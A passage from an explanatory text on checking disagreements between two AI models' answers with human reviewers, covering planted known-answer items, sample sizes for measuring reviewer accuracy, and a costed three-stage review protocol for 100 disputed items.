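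"High performer" here meant someone who did well on the task itself. Qualifications are a weaker guide, as the results for the Greek teachers with postgraduate degrees showed.

### Planting items with known answers

A project can measure a reviewer's accuracy by mixing in disputes it has already settled by other means, since accuracy can't be measured on disputes whose answers are unknown. Experimenters plant errors in a similar way to measure over-reliance. The settled disputes should include some where only the first model was right, some where only the second was, and some where neither was, because a reviewer who always prefers the same style will do well on one group and badly on another.

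The planted errors should be real mistakes made by the models under review, not invented ones. The correct answers must also come from a source other than a vote among models, or reviewers will score higher for sharing the models' errors.

Small sets of planted items give only rough estimates of a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who gets 16 of 20 right scores 80%, but her true accuracy could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. That range includes the 63% needed in the first example of two models. If a reviewer is right about 70% of the time, a project needs about 165 planted items to measure her accuracy to within seven points.

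### A protocol for 100 disputed items

Researchers compiling systematic reviews of medical studies already follow a similar sequence. Two people separately decide whether each study qualifies, then compare their decisions, and a third person settles any disagreements they can't resolve by discussion. Replacing one of the first two people with an AI would give a procedure close to Berger and colleagues'.

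In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of whether models decline to answer when they should, three annotators labelled the same 100 answers without seeing which model had written them or how the LLM judges had labelled them. The judges agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. Most of the disagreements came from nine answers that first declined to respond and then denied the question's premise. A pilot would have revealed this pattern, and one added sentence in the instructions could have settled how to label such answers.

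Suppose a developer has 100 two-option questions on which models A and B disagree, and knows from past tests that A wins about 63% of such disputes. The developer writes the review instructions, tries them on ten other disputes, and plants 20 items among the 100 questions: eight that A got right, eight that B got right, and four faulty questions with no correct option. The review then has three stages.

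1. A non-specialist reads each question and any source material, without the models' answers, and gives an answer, "neither" or "cannot tell". If she gives the same answer as A, it stands.
2. Every other item goes to a specialist, who also answers before seeing anything else. She then sees both models' answers, in random order and without names, with quoted evidence but no arguments. She may change her answer if she notes the specific evidence that changed her mind.
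3. The specialist also reads ten of the items that stood after the first stage. They arrive mixed in with the others, so she doesn't know which they are.

The table compares this procedure with simpler ones. It assumes that the non-specialist can't tell on 20 items and is right on 65% of the rest, and that the specialist is right on 85% of the items she reads. It leaves out the planted items and the ten extra checks.

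| Procedure | Non-specialist reads | Specialist reads | Right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with A | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| The non-specialist decides, guessing when unsure | 100 | 0 | 62 |
| The specialist reads 57 items chosen at random, and A's answer stands on the rest | 0 | 57 | 76 |
| The protocol | 100 | 57 | 81 |
| The specialist reads everything | 0 | 100 | 85 |

The non-specialist's own rulings would add nothing, but she is useful for choosing which items the specialist reads. The estimate is somewhat optimistic because the items she selects are probably harder than average for the specialist too.

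At five minutes an item, the non-specialist needs ten hours for 120 items. The specialist reads 57 disputes, ten checks and 20 planted items, which takes 14.5 hours at ten minutes each. A coordinator might need another day to find the planted items, remove the names and analyse the results. Reading all 120 items would take the specialist 20 hours. The protocol uses ten hours of a non-specialist's time to save five and a half of a specialist's, and produces about four more errors. Unless specialists are scarce or cost far more than non-specialists, the developer should let the specialist read everything.

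The ten checks matter because, under these assumptions, about 10 of the 43 answers that stand after the first stage would be wrong. If the specialist rejects three or four of the ten she checks, she should read the other 33 as well.

The planted items measure how often each person is right when A is right, when B is right and when neither is. To estimate accuracy on real disputes, the developer has to weight those rates by how often each situation occurs. For example, a reviewer who is right on 75% of the items that A got right and 60% of those that B got right would settle about 69% of ordinary disputes correctly if A is right in 63% of them and B in the rest. The specialist's two recorded answers show whether seeing the models' answers helped or misled her. With 20 planted items in each batch, measuring either person's accuracy to within seven percentage points would take about eight batches.
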